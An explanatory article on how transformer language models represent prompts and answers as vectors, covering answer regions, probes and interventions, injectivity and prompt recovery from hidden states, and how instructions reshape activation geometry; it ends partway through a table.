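# How language models represent prompts and answers as vectors, and what the geometry explains

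## How text becomes vectors and vectors become words

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such networks, and nearly all large language models share one design, the decoder-only transformer. The network turns a prompt into lists of numbers, changes those lists over a few dozen layers, and turns the last list back into a word.

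A vector is a list of numbers, which can also be treated as a point in a space. Two numbers fix a point on a map, and three fix a point in a room. A list of 4,096 numbers fixes a point in a space nobody can picture, but distances, directions and angles work there much as they do in a room. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models often use this geometry to explain what the models do. They describe concepts as directions or curved surfaces, answers as regions, and the process of getting from a question to an answer as movement between points. Part of this account is true by definition, which anyone can check by writing out the arithmetic. The rest is a hypothesis about what the network learned in training, and only experiments can support it.

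### From a prompt to a final vector

Before a prompt reaches the network, a fixed program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. In most vocabularies, each of the five words in the prompt "The capital of France is" makes one token, while a rare surname might make three or four. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its family of open models, describes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The tokenizer turns the example prompt into five whole numbers, each giving a token's position in the vocabulary list.

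Each index selects one vector, the token's embedding, from a table. The embedding for "France" is the same in a question about capitals as in a recipe. The number of entries in an embedding is the model's width, d. For the smallest Llama 3 model, d is 4,096, so the embedding table alone holds about 524 million numbers. Sizes vary a good deal between models. In the table below, the Llama figures come from Meta's paper and the DeepSeek figures from *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast such models can run.

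| Model | Layers | Width | Attention heads per layer | Feed-forward neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 14,336 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 64 | 28,672 |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 128 | 53,248 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 61 | 7,168 | 128 | separate "expert" blocks in most layers |

The model also needs information about word order, since "The capital of France is" and "France is the capital of" have much the same tokens. The older GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, 2025). Llama instead rotates some of the vectors inside the attention step by an angle that depends on position.

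From here on the model holds one running vector for each position, five in all. This is the activation vector, which the literature also calls the hidden state or the residual stream. Every layer adds two updates to it. With hₗ for the vector at some position after layer l:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attention update + feed-forward update

Each update is added to the existing vector, so the final vector is the embedding plus all the updates, 64 in a 32-layer model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, calls this additive form central to the field because it lets researchers work out what each component contributed.

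Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. A layer has many attention heads, each with its own learned matrices. From the vector x at every position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x. It then compares the query at position t with the key at each position s up to and including t:

aₜₛ = exp(qₜ · kₛ / √m) / Σᵣ exp(qₜ · kᵣ / √m)

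Here m is the number of entries in the query (128 in Llama 3), the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products, and the sum runs over all positions r up to t. The weights aₜₛ are positive and add up to one. The head uses them to take a weighted average of the values vₛ, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix to restore it to full width, and adds the result to the running vector at t.

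In the example, the last position starts with the embedding of "is", which contains nothing about France. If a head's query at "is" matches its key at "France", the head copies part of the vector at "France" to the last position. The vector at "France" can't contain anything about "is", because no position receives information from a later one.

The feed-forward update works on each position separately:

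update = W_out g(W_in x)

The matrix W_in produces one number per neuron, and g is a simple non-linear function, which in the original transformer set negative numbers to zero. W_out holds one vector per neuron, and the update is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, follow earlier work by Geva and colleagues in describing this as a kind of memory. Each neuron has a key, which responds to a pattern in x, and a value, which it adds to the running vector when that pattern is present. For example, a neuron might respond to "capital" together with "France" and add a vector that favours "Paris". In practice the arithmetic is similar, but the same fact is often spread over many neurons and layers.

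Modern models normalise the vector before each update and once more after the last layer. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The division alone gives every vector of width 4,096 a length of √4096 = 64.

Then the model turns the final vector h at the last position into words. A second table, the unembedding matrix, holds one vector wᵢ for each token i. The score of the token, its logit, is zᵢ = wᵢ · h, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

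pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A program outside the network picks the next token, either by drawing at random according to these probabilities (sampling) or by always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding).

The vector at "is" therefore represents different things at different layers. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, the vector encodes little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer, while at the last layer a single matrix multiplication can turn it into a prediction of the next token. It is harder to work out what the vector represents in the layers between.

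### Answer regions

The last step is simple enough to describe completely. Token i has the highest score when wᵢ · h is larger than wⱼ · h for every other token j, or equivalently when

(wᵢ − wⱼ) · h > 0 for every j other than i.

The answer region of token i is the set of all final vectors h that meet these conditions. Each condition divides the space along a flat boundary through the origin and keeps one half. The remaining region is a convex cone. If h and h′ are both in it, then so is h + h′, since the sum of two positive numbers is positive, and so is any positive multiple of h. Some models, though not most current ones, add a fixed bias to each logit. The boundaries are then still flat but no longer all pass through the origin, and the regions are convex without being cones.

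Two dimensions and three tokens are enough to see it. Let the unembedding vectors be (2, 0) for Paris, (0, 2) for Rome and (−1, −1) for Berlin, and let the final vector be h = (2, 1). The scores are

- Paris: 2·2 + 0·1 = 4
- Rome: 0·2 + 2·1 = 2
- Berlin: −1·2 − 1·1 = −3

The exponentials of these are about 54.60, 7.39 and 0.05, which add up to 62.04. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.880, 0.119 and 0.001.

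If h is (x, y), Paris scores higher than Rome when (2, −2) · (x, y) > 0, which means x > y. It scores higher than Berlin when (3, 1) · (x, y) > 0, which means y > −3x. The Paris region is therefore a wedge with its point at the origin. Its upper edge runs up and to the right along y = x, where Paris and Rome tie. Its lower edge runs steeply down and to the right along y = −3x, where Paris and Berlin tie. The wedge is about 117 degrees wide, and either Rome or Berlin scores highest in the rest of the plane.

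Doubling h to (4, 2) doubles every score. Paris still has the highest score, and its probability rises from 0.880 to 0.982. The length of h therefore affects the winning token's margin, but only the direction determines which token wins. In real models, the final normalisation mostly removes the effect of length. The cones remain because dividing a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction, and we can fold the learned factors into the vectors wᵢ.

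It is tempting to describe the winner as the token whose vector lies nearest to h. That is wrong in general. Take h = (0.1, −0.1) in the toy example. The nearest of the three vectors is Berlin's, yet the scores are 0.2 for Paris, 0 for Berlin and −0.2 for Rome, so Paris wins. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the nearest-vector rule for models that use one table for both embedding and unembedding, but the rule also needs all the vectors to have the same length, and they do not. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, work out the correct version. Without a bias, it rests on the identity

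‖h − wᵢ/2‖² − ‖wᵢ‖²/4 = ‖h‖² − wᵢ · h

Since ‖h‖² is the same for every token, the token with the smallest value on the left has the highest score. That value is the squared distance from h to wᵢ/2, minus a correction that grows with the length of wᵢ. This rule divides the space of h into regions according to which token scores highest, a partition called a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram.

Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one of these cells, and a category such as "pet" as a union of cells. Any unembedding matrix, even one filled with random numbers, produces convex cells, so their existence is no evidence that the model's vectors are organised by meaning. Any such organisation would have to lie in which cells are neighbours, and even those patterns can arise by chance. Ma and Wolfinger cite a 2025 result by Golechha and colleagues that some geometric structures reported in language models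 also appear for random sets of concepts, because the space has so many dimensions.

A token can also have no region, which happens when its vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, the shape a rubber sheet would make if stretched around them. For example, a fourth toy token at (0.2, 0.2) lies inside the triangle of Paris, Rome and Berlin, so no h gives it the highest score. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) reports that such tokens are rare in real models.

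Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, drew the regions of a real model, the small Qwen-2 with half a billion parameters. They took a flat slice through the space of final vectors that contained the vectors for three prompts, "The quick brown fox", "https://" and "In a distant future", and coloured each point by its most probable next token. The three vectors fell in the regions for "jumps", "www" and the comma, respectively.

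All this applies to the last layer. The logit lens multiplies a vector from an earlier layer by the unembedding matrix, but for most of the network, the region that vector falls in may have little to do with what the model will output. *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds* (2026) tested this at 256,577 positions, using a penalty that is high where the leading tokens are nearly tied. In layers 4 to 20, the penalty had no relation to the model's eventual prediction error. In layers 24 to 28, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.29, because positions the model would eventually get right often still lay close to a boundary. The correlation became strongly positive, at 0.84, only in layers 31 and 32.

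### A long answer is a path

One pass through the network yields one token. If that token is "Paris", the program appends it to the prompt and runs the network again on "The capital of France is Paris". The next token might be a full stop or a comma. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

The new token, "Paris", becomes input like any other. Its position starts from the token's fixed embedding, and at every layer its attention heads use the keys and values of all earlier positions. Later tokens cannot change these keys and values, so in practice the program keeps them in memory and computes only the new position. The next step uses the chosen token and the vectors from lower layers, but not the final vector that produced "Paris". Attention in each layer takes its input from the layer below, so the last layer's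 output is used only to choose a token.

A 200-token answer therefore involves 200 final vectors, and under greedy decoding each lies in the region of the token that follows. The path from one final vector to the next is made of jumps, such as from the region of "Paris" to the region of the comma. (Researchers also speak of a path through the layers at a single position, which is a different movement that happens in full for every token.) No single point represents the whole answer. Meyer and colleagues show that the next token depends only on the last position's final vector, but determining the next several tokens requires the vectors of the whole prompt. They therefore define the region of a sequence as a set of d × m tables of numbers, where d is the model's width and m is the number of tokens in the prompt. For the five-token France prompt and a width of 4,096, one such table has 20,480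 entries. These regions shrink rapidly as the sequence gets longer, and the model's width limits how many different outputs are possible.

Sampling can produce different answers to the same prompt. With the toy probabilities, about one run in eight would produce "Rome", and everything afterwards would continue a text that contains "Rome". However, if an answer has a probability above one half, greedy decoding would produce it too. Each of its tokens must also have had a probability above one half, which made it the most probable token at that step.

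### Models that do compare whole texts

Language models generate answers one token at a time. They do not, as is often believed, store finished answers and look up the one nearest to the question. The only fixed list at the output is the vocabulary, and its entries are single tokens. A store of all possible ten-token answers would need about 10⁵¹ entries. The feed-forward layers somewhat resemble a memory, as the description in terms of keys and values suggests, but a neuron retrieves a vector and adds it to a running sum. The model makes thousands of these additions before choosing each token.

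The mistake probably comes partly from a different kind of system, document search, which does work by nearness. An embedding model turns each whole text into a single vector. The search engine computes the vectors of all its documents in advance, then computes the query's vector and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to it.

The two kinds are easier to confuse because they are closely related. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, built search models from Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. They append an end marker to the text and use the last-layer vector at that marker as the embedding of the whole text. Its width is 1,024, 2,560 or 4,096, depending on the model. (This is a different sense of "embedding" from the fixed vector of a single token.) *Yalda-Embedding* (2026), a paper on Persian document search, mentions another method that lets attention run in both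 directions, which a model that writes text token by token cannot do.

The real difference is in the training. A generative model learns to give a high probability to the token that actually came next. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to bring a query q close to a relevant document d⁺ and push it away from irrelevant ones. Leaving out some refinements, training makes this quantity small:

−log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, d)/τ) ]

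The sum runs over the relevant document and the irrelevant ones, τ is a constant, and s is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Training makes the distance between texts meaningful in such a model. A generative model isn't explicitly trained to give nearby vectors to prompts with similar answers. It may well do so, but this needs to be shown.

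Zhang and colleagues also made a reranker from the same base models, but it uses answer regions instead of the distances that the search model uses. It takes a single prompt containing a query, a document, and a question about whether the document is relevant, then computes a score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token.

Representing each text as a single vector limits what a search can retrieve. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved that for any fixed number of entries per vector, there are combinations of documents that no query can return as its top results with a clear margin. At the margin they consider typical, the vectors need at least 425 entries to make every possible set of 100 documents out of a million retrievable. This bound understates what is needed in practice. For pairs out of 100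 documents it gives 4 entries, but the researchers needed more than 18 even when they adjusted the vectors directly to solve the task, with no language involved.

### Probes, interventions and flattened pictures

For the layers between embedding and unembedding there is no dictionary. Researchers rely mostly on three kinds of evidence.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from activation vectors. To build one for sentiment, a researcher collects the vectors a model computes for positive and negative reviews, fits a direction u and a constant b so that u · h + b is positive for one group and negative for the other, and tests the result on new reviews. High accuracy shows that the vectors contain information about sentiment. Researchers usually check this result with a control task, in which they shuffle the labels and train the probe again. If it does almost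 as well on the shuffled labels, its original accuracy is little evidence about the model. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it could be present in a form the probe is too simple to detect.

A probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds. The vectors may carry information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, although probes found little there. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report a related problem with a probe for true and false statements in a language model.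 The internal features that aligned best with the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour, and the researchers could not identify those from the probe's geometry alone.

In an intervention, a researcher changes an activation vector while the model runs and observes the effect on the output. Activation patching replaces the vector with one from a run on another prompt. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a model predicts "Italy", but the prediction becomes "France" when a researcher replaces the output of one feed-forward block with that block's output from a run on a second prompt. A researcher can also remove a direction from an activation vector h. If u is a vector of length one in that direction, h − (h · u)u is h without its component along u. In the toy example, removing the direction of Paris minus Rome changes h from (2, 1) to (1.5,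 1.5), which gives both cities a score of 3.

A steering vector is a vector v added to an activation h to push the output toward some behaviour, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. To compute v, researchers usually take the average activation over prompts that show the behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that do not. Adding (−1, 1) to the toy vector gives (1, 2), and the model now outputs Rome with the probability Paris had before. This example is a little too easy because the scores at the last layer are defined so that adding enough of the vector w for any token with a region of its own will produce that token, or at least one close to it. Researchers learn more about the model when they intervene many layers earlier and have predicted a specific change in advance.

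Interventions show that something in the vector affects the model's output, which a probe cannot show. But Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector may affect several features at once or work through a mechanism the model does not normally use, and that a vector found on one set of prompts may fail on another. An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because a model can hold the same information in several places, and later components sometimes compensate for damage to earlier ones.

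The third kind of evidence is dimension reduction, which reduces vectors with thousands of entries to two or three so that people can look at them. The standard method is principal component analysis. The first principal component is the direction along which the vectors vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. Plotting the first two keeps as much of the variance as any flat projection can. UMAP, a non-linear alternative, is designed to keep neighbours together and is good at showing clusters, but it loses linear structure and its results depend on settings the user chooses.

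Such plots are useful for noticing shapes, but they are easy to overinterpret. A few very long vectors can hide the pattern in all the others, and Ning and colleagues found such vectors at the first position of the text in both GPT-2 and Llama. A more serious problem is that the variance along an axis doesn't show how much that axis matters to the model. Suppose a model's vectors vary by ±10 along one axis depending on the language of the text, and by ±1 along another depending on the answer. The first component then captures 99% of the variance and nothing about the answer, but a later layer can still use the smaller axis by giving it a large weight.

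In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to classify two features of its input, one easy and one hard, and got both right on new data. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. As a result, a plot of the main components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and no visible trace of the hard one. They report similar biases in transformers.

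### What there is to test

The geometric account of language models bundles together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that the vectors hold the relevant information, such as the topic of the prompt, the day of the week it mentions, or the answer the model is about to give. Probes with proper controls can establish this, and so can any method that reconstructs the text from the vectors. It is the least surprising of the three claims, because the vectors are all the model has to work with, but it is still useful to know which information is held at each layer and position.

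Another is that the arrangement of the vectors reflects meaning and answers, so that related inputs lie near each other, or along a line or curve that follows some order in the world. The best-known version is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts are directions. *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) provides looser evidence. It found that prompts whose next tokens are harder to predict have vectors spread over more dimensions. This correlation links geometry to performance but doesn't show what the arrangement does.

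The strongest claim is that the model uses the arrangement to compute. If so, moving a vector along the supposed direction or curve should change the answer as the geometry predicts, and moving it equally far in another direction should not. The last layer passes this test by construction, but testing earlier layers requires an experiment.

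## Recovering a prompt from the model's internal vectors

A model can only answer from what its vectors contain, so it matters how much of the prompt they keep. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors at the last position. If the map from prompts to these vectors is injective, meaning that it never sends two inputs to the same output, the last vector alone determines the whole prompt, down to a trailing newline.

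The result is surprising because many steps inside a transformer lose information. Normalisation gives the same result for a vector and its double. An attention head that takes the plain average of its inputs gets 2 from both 1 and 3 and 2 and 2. But a step that merges some points can still keep apart the ones that actually occur. For example, squaring merges 2 with −2 but keeps 1, 2 and 3 apart. A fixed vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many prompts, and a continuous space with thousands of dimensions has plenty of room to give each one a different vector.

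### Why collisions are so unlikely

Two different prompts collide if the model produces the same final vector at the last position of each. The proof shows that collisions require very special parameter values, that random initialisation avoids these values, and that training does not lead to them.

For two fixed prompts, consider the squared distance between their vectors:

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

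The network computes r using additions, multiplications, exponentials, divisions by positive numbers and smooth neuron functions. All of these are real-analytic, meaning that a power series gives their exact values near every point. Combinations of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, so D is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. For example, x² − y² is zero only on two crossing lines, which have no area. This property can fail for functions with corners, such as max(0, x), which is zero for every negative x but not for positive x.

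Nikolaou and colleagues therefore need only one θ for which the two vectors differ, and they construct it by hand. If the prompts have different last tokens or different lengths, they switch off all the updates. The last vector is then just an embedding plus a position vector, and they choose these so that the two sums differ. Otherwise the prompts first differ at some earlier position, and they set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to that position and copies information about its token. Either way D is not zero everywhere, so the values of θ that make this pair collide have measure zero. There are finitely many pairs, so the values that cause any collision also have measure zero. Developers draw a model's initial parameters from a continuous distribution such as a bell curve, so the probability of drawing a θ that causes a collision is zero.

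Nikolaou and colleagues prove that when a transformer is trained by gradient descent with a step size η between 0 and 1, the probability of a collision stays at zero after any finite number of steps, whichever batches of text the training uses. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss. In principle, a step can send many starting points to the same place. For example, with a single parameter, a loss of θ²/2 and a step size of 1, one step sends every starting value to 0. In the transformer, however, each step is locally reversible except on a set of measure zero, so it may stretch or bend a region of parameter space but cannot flatten the region into a set without volume.

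"Almost surely" allows exceptions, and they are easy to build. If two tokens have identical embeddings, swapping one for the other leaves every vector unchanged. Someone could also make two position vectors equal and tune the other weights to suppress any remaining information about order.

Some of the proof's assumptions are mild. The neuron function must be real-analytic, which rules out the original transformer's function, but all 18 modern models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use a function that qualifies. Their formal model adds a learned vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, so the proof doesn't strictly cover Llama, which encodes position with rotations. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) treats standard position encodings as covered and extends the argument to Adam, the kind of optimiser that developers mostly use.

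A more serious gap is that computers train models in finite precision, where parameters can only take values on a grid. The entire grid has measure zero, so a theorem about avoiding sets of measure zero cannot strictly rule out any point on it. Von Strauss lists low-precision updates and gradient clipping among the common practices that the proof does not cover. The question is therefore partly empirical for real models.

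### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-position vectors of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. They set the threshold for a collision at a distance of 10⁻⁶ and found none in any model or layer. These are the smallest distances for four of the models:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
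|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Even the smallest distance is a thousand times the threshold. The distances increase with depth, but so does the length of the vectors. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average vector length at each layer, the separation stayed roughly constant, so the increase doesn't show that later layers separate prompts better.

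Randomly sampled prompts mostly have little in common, so Nikolaou and colleagues also ran a harder test. They took the ten prompts whose vectors lay closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. They again found no collisions in either GPT-2 Small or the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model. That is ten times the number of token pairs in Gemma's vocabulary, but GPT-2 has only 50,257 tokens, so the same procedure would give about 13 billion pairs. Either search covers a tiny fraction of all possible prompts and is evidence mainly about prompts that differ in their last token.

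### Reading the prompt back

Injectivity guarantees that only one prompt fits a given vector, but it doesn't provide a way to find that prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm, SipIt, to find it. SipIt requires the model and the vectors from one layer at every position in the prompt.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "a b". The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, because no position receives information from later ones. SipIt runs the model on "a", "b" and "c", and only "a" reproduces the first vector. It then runs "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" reproduces the second. This takes at most 6 trials, while checking every two-token prompt would take 9. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary, SipIt needs at most about a million trials, while there are around 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

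To avoid testing most of the vocabulary, SipIt treats the unknown embedding as a list of adjustable numbers and uses gradients to move it towards a value that would produce the observed vector. It tries nearby tokens first, rather than going through the vocabulary in a fixed order. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it tested less than 0.25% of the vocabulary on average for each token it recovered.

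Nikolaou and colleagues ran SipIt on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each in GPT-2 Small, a tenth of them random strings of tokens. SipIt recovered every prompt exactly, in an average of 28 seconds, while trying tokens in random order took about 65 minutes. Słowikowski and Majewski (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026) later ran the released code on 100 ten-token prompts and also recovered them all. Their own method picks a token only after it finishes adjusting the embedding. With its fastest settings, it recovered exactly 35% of prompts from web pages and 10% of those from Wikipedia. With more adjustment steps and many more candidate tokens to check, it recovered 97.5% of the web prompts. Its errors were mostly on common function words, whose embeddings are close to many others.

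These results matter for privacy because services often store or transmit internal vectors, and anyone who has the model and a full set of vectors can recover the text. By the theorem, the last vector alone determines the prompt, but none of the experiments recovers a prompt from that vector alone. Without the earlier vectors, a search can't check one token at a time, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work.

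In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) trained networks to translate GPT-2's vectors back into text. A network given the vectors at all 32 positions recovered 94% of texts exactly, while one of similar size given a single vector recovered none and got only 7.8% of tokens right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a better network might recover more, but it shows that a text can be hard to recover from a vector that determines it.

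A prompt can also be hard to recover exactly from a model's outputs. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) gave a model a hidden instruction to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. In theory, under mild conditions, no other instruction fits the numbers equally well if there are enough of them. In practice, their method recovered approximations of the instruction, and 18 out of 20 named the right animal.

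### How much rounding the vectors can take

Whether two vectors stay distinct in a real computer depends on how far apart they are. Von Strauss defines the margin m of a set of prompts as the smallest distance between any two of their vectors. No two vectors can become equal if each moves by less than m/2, but if they can move farther than that, the closest two can both land on the point halfway between them.

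This gives a simple condition for safe rounding. Rounding each entry to the nearest multiple of δ changes it by at most δ/2, so a vector with d entries moves by at most √d · δ/2. The vectors therefore stay distinct whenever

δ < m / √d

For a width of 4,096, √d is 64. With the margin of 0.620 from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, any δ below about 0.0097 is safe. Coarser rounding may also be harmless, but the condition doesn't guarantee it.

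Von Strauss tested this on vectors from Llama and Qwen models, using 100,000 texts. There were no collisions at normal precision, or after rounding the entries to 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. At 4 bits, which allows only 16, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding method probably increased the number of collisions. Von Strauss spaced the levels evenly across a range set by the largest entry in each layer, so a few extreme values could make the steps very coarse for all the other entries.

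Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's weights. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model that can still compute its vectors at higher precision. Von Strauss rounded the vectors themselves, after the model computed them.

Long prompts can be hard to recover even without deliberate rounding. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, two sequences that differ only by an extra repetition of the last token get final vectors that become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. Averages behave similarly. The average of one 0 and a thousand 1s is about 0.999001, and adding another 1 raises it by only about a millionth. Sixteen-bit numbers cannot represent such a small difference near 1, so the computer stores the same number for both averages. The injectivity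 theorem still holds because the two averages are different real numbers.

Sixteen-bit storage also sets a hard limit on how many prompts a single vector can distinguish. A vector with 4,096 sixteen-bit entries holds 65,536 bits, and picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits. Above roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share one. Current models accept much longer prompts, so a single stored vector cannot identify every prompt a model can take, although anyone is unlikely to come across a collision by chance.

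### Information that is present and information that is used

The injectivity theorem holds at initialisation, so even an untrained network with random weights gives every prompt its own vector. Injectivity is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything about language.

Injectivity doesn't guarantee that similar prompts have nearby vectors, since assigning each prompt a random point would be injective too. The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama and Mistral were nearly identical code snippets, often differing only in newlines at the end. This shows that almost identical texts can have nearby vectors, but not that texts with similar meanings do. Distinct vectors can also be hard to tell apart. *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (2025) reports that in the deeper layers of a Llama-style model, the attention values of similar tokens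 often fall in overlapping regions.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a probe never fails because the information is missing. That is right, at least at full precision, but it also makes a successful probe less impressive. If the vector determines the whole prompt, a powerful enough probe could compute anything that can be computed from the prompt, such as whether it has a prime number of letters, even if the model never computed this. A successful probe is therefore informative only if it is too simple to compute the answer itself.

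Information is present in a vector if some function can recover it. The model uses that information if changing it, while leaving the rest of the vector alone, changes what the model does. Information can be present without being used, as researchers have found in experiments on multi-step questions and on counting characters.

In one test for collisions, Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 random passages from Wikipedia and ended each with the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The most probable next token was always "dog", but the vectors in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B were all at least 6.2 apart. They lay at different points in the answer region of "dog", so each was enough to determine which passage came before the request, even though the passage didn't change the top choice. The passage may still have affected the probabilities of other tokens, or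 what the model would write later.

Bell tested what models use by intervening on the directions to which the loss is most sensitive. For each text in a sample, Bell computed the gradient of the loss with respect to a vector in the middle of the network, which measures how much a tiny change in each entry would affect the prediction. Bell then found the 128 directions that captured most of these gradients, and either deleted them from the vector or kept only them. The table shows how far the next-token probabilities moved in each case, measured by the median KL divergence in nats, which is zero when nothing changes.

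| Model | Width | Deleting the 128 directions | Keeping only the 128 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 5.85 | 2.97 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 7.01 | 4.26 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2,048 | 0.006 | 3.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 5.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 0.201 | 10.54 |

In the newer models, deleting the most sensitive directions barely affects the prediction, while keeping only those directions ruins it. This is the opposite of what one would expect, and of what happens in GPT-2. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and deleting a direction is a large change. Bell notes that extending the small-change approximation to the deletion would predict a large effect, so the approximation cannot explain the result. The later layers recover from the deletion, perhaps because the other directions hold much of the same information.

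Another problem is that Bell estimated the directions for Mistral and the larger models from only 200 texts. When Bell split a sample of 400 texts in half, the directions from one half captured only 5–7% of the squared length of the gradients in the other, compared with about 3% for random directions. On new text, the deleted directions were therefore not much more sensitive than random ones. Much of the difference between the two interventions may arise because one deleted only 128 of Mistral's 4,096 dimensions, while the other deleted the remaining 3,968. Bell suggests that GPT-2 behaves differently because of its architecture and training, but the cause could also be better estimates, since the GPT-2 models are the only ones for which Bell used more texts than the vector has entries.

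The effect of keeping only 128 directions is informative even if the estimates are poor. Across ten models, Bell found that restricting the vectors to k out of d directions shrinks the typical distance between neighbouring prompts to roughly √(k/d) of the original. For Mistral with 128 directions, this is about 18%. The restricted vectors still differed from prompt to prompt, but the rest of the network could no longer predict the next token from them.

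## The same text under different instructions

A model can read the same short story after being asked what emotion the story expresses or after being asked for its topic. The final vectors have to fall in different answer regions, such as those of "joy" and "career". Injectivity guarantees that the two vectors differ, but it doesn't determine whether the instruction moves every story's vector in the same way or changes the vectors' positions relative to one another.

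Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested this on six models in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026). They gave the texts in the table below to OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The other three models, BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, also accept images.

| Dataset | Items | Instruction A asks for | Instruction B asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmotionalStory | 1,920 stories | topic | emotion |
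| WritingStyle | 1,440 passages | topic | writing style |
| Number | 1,247 sentences | numbers mentioned | kind of numerical task |
| EmoSet | 1,600 images | content | emotion evoked |
| StyleTransfer | 1,920 images | scene | artistic style |
| COCO | 1,000 photographs | whether there are people | how many people |

For every item, they recorded the activation vector at the last position of the prompt, which can depend on both the instruction and the item. In early layers, changing the instruction barely moved this vector. The squared distance between the two versions was at most about 1% of the vector's squared length. By the last layers, it was between 10% and 100%.

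### Five kinds of map

Cheng and Kriegeskorte then looked for a single rule that turns every item's vector under instruction A into its vector under instruction B. They tried five kinds of rule, each more flexible than the last. In the table, x is a vector minus the average over all items, b is a fixed vector, c is a positive number, Q is a rotation or reflection, D multiplies each entry by its own factor, and M is any matrix.

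| Map | Formula | Example | Result for (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | x + b | add (3, 0) | (5, 1) |
| Rigid map with uniform scaling | cQx + b | turn 90° anticlockwise, then double | (−2, 4) |
| Rigid map with axis scaling | DQx + b | turn 90° anticlockwise, then multiply the entries by 3 and ½ | (−3, 1) |
| Affine map | Mx + b | add the second entry to the first | (3, 1) |
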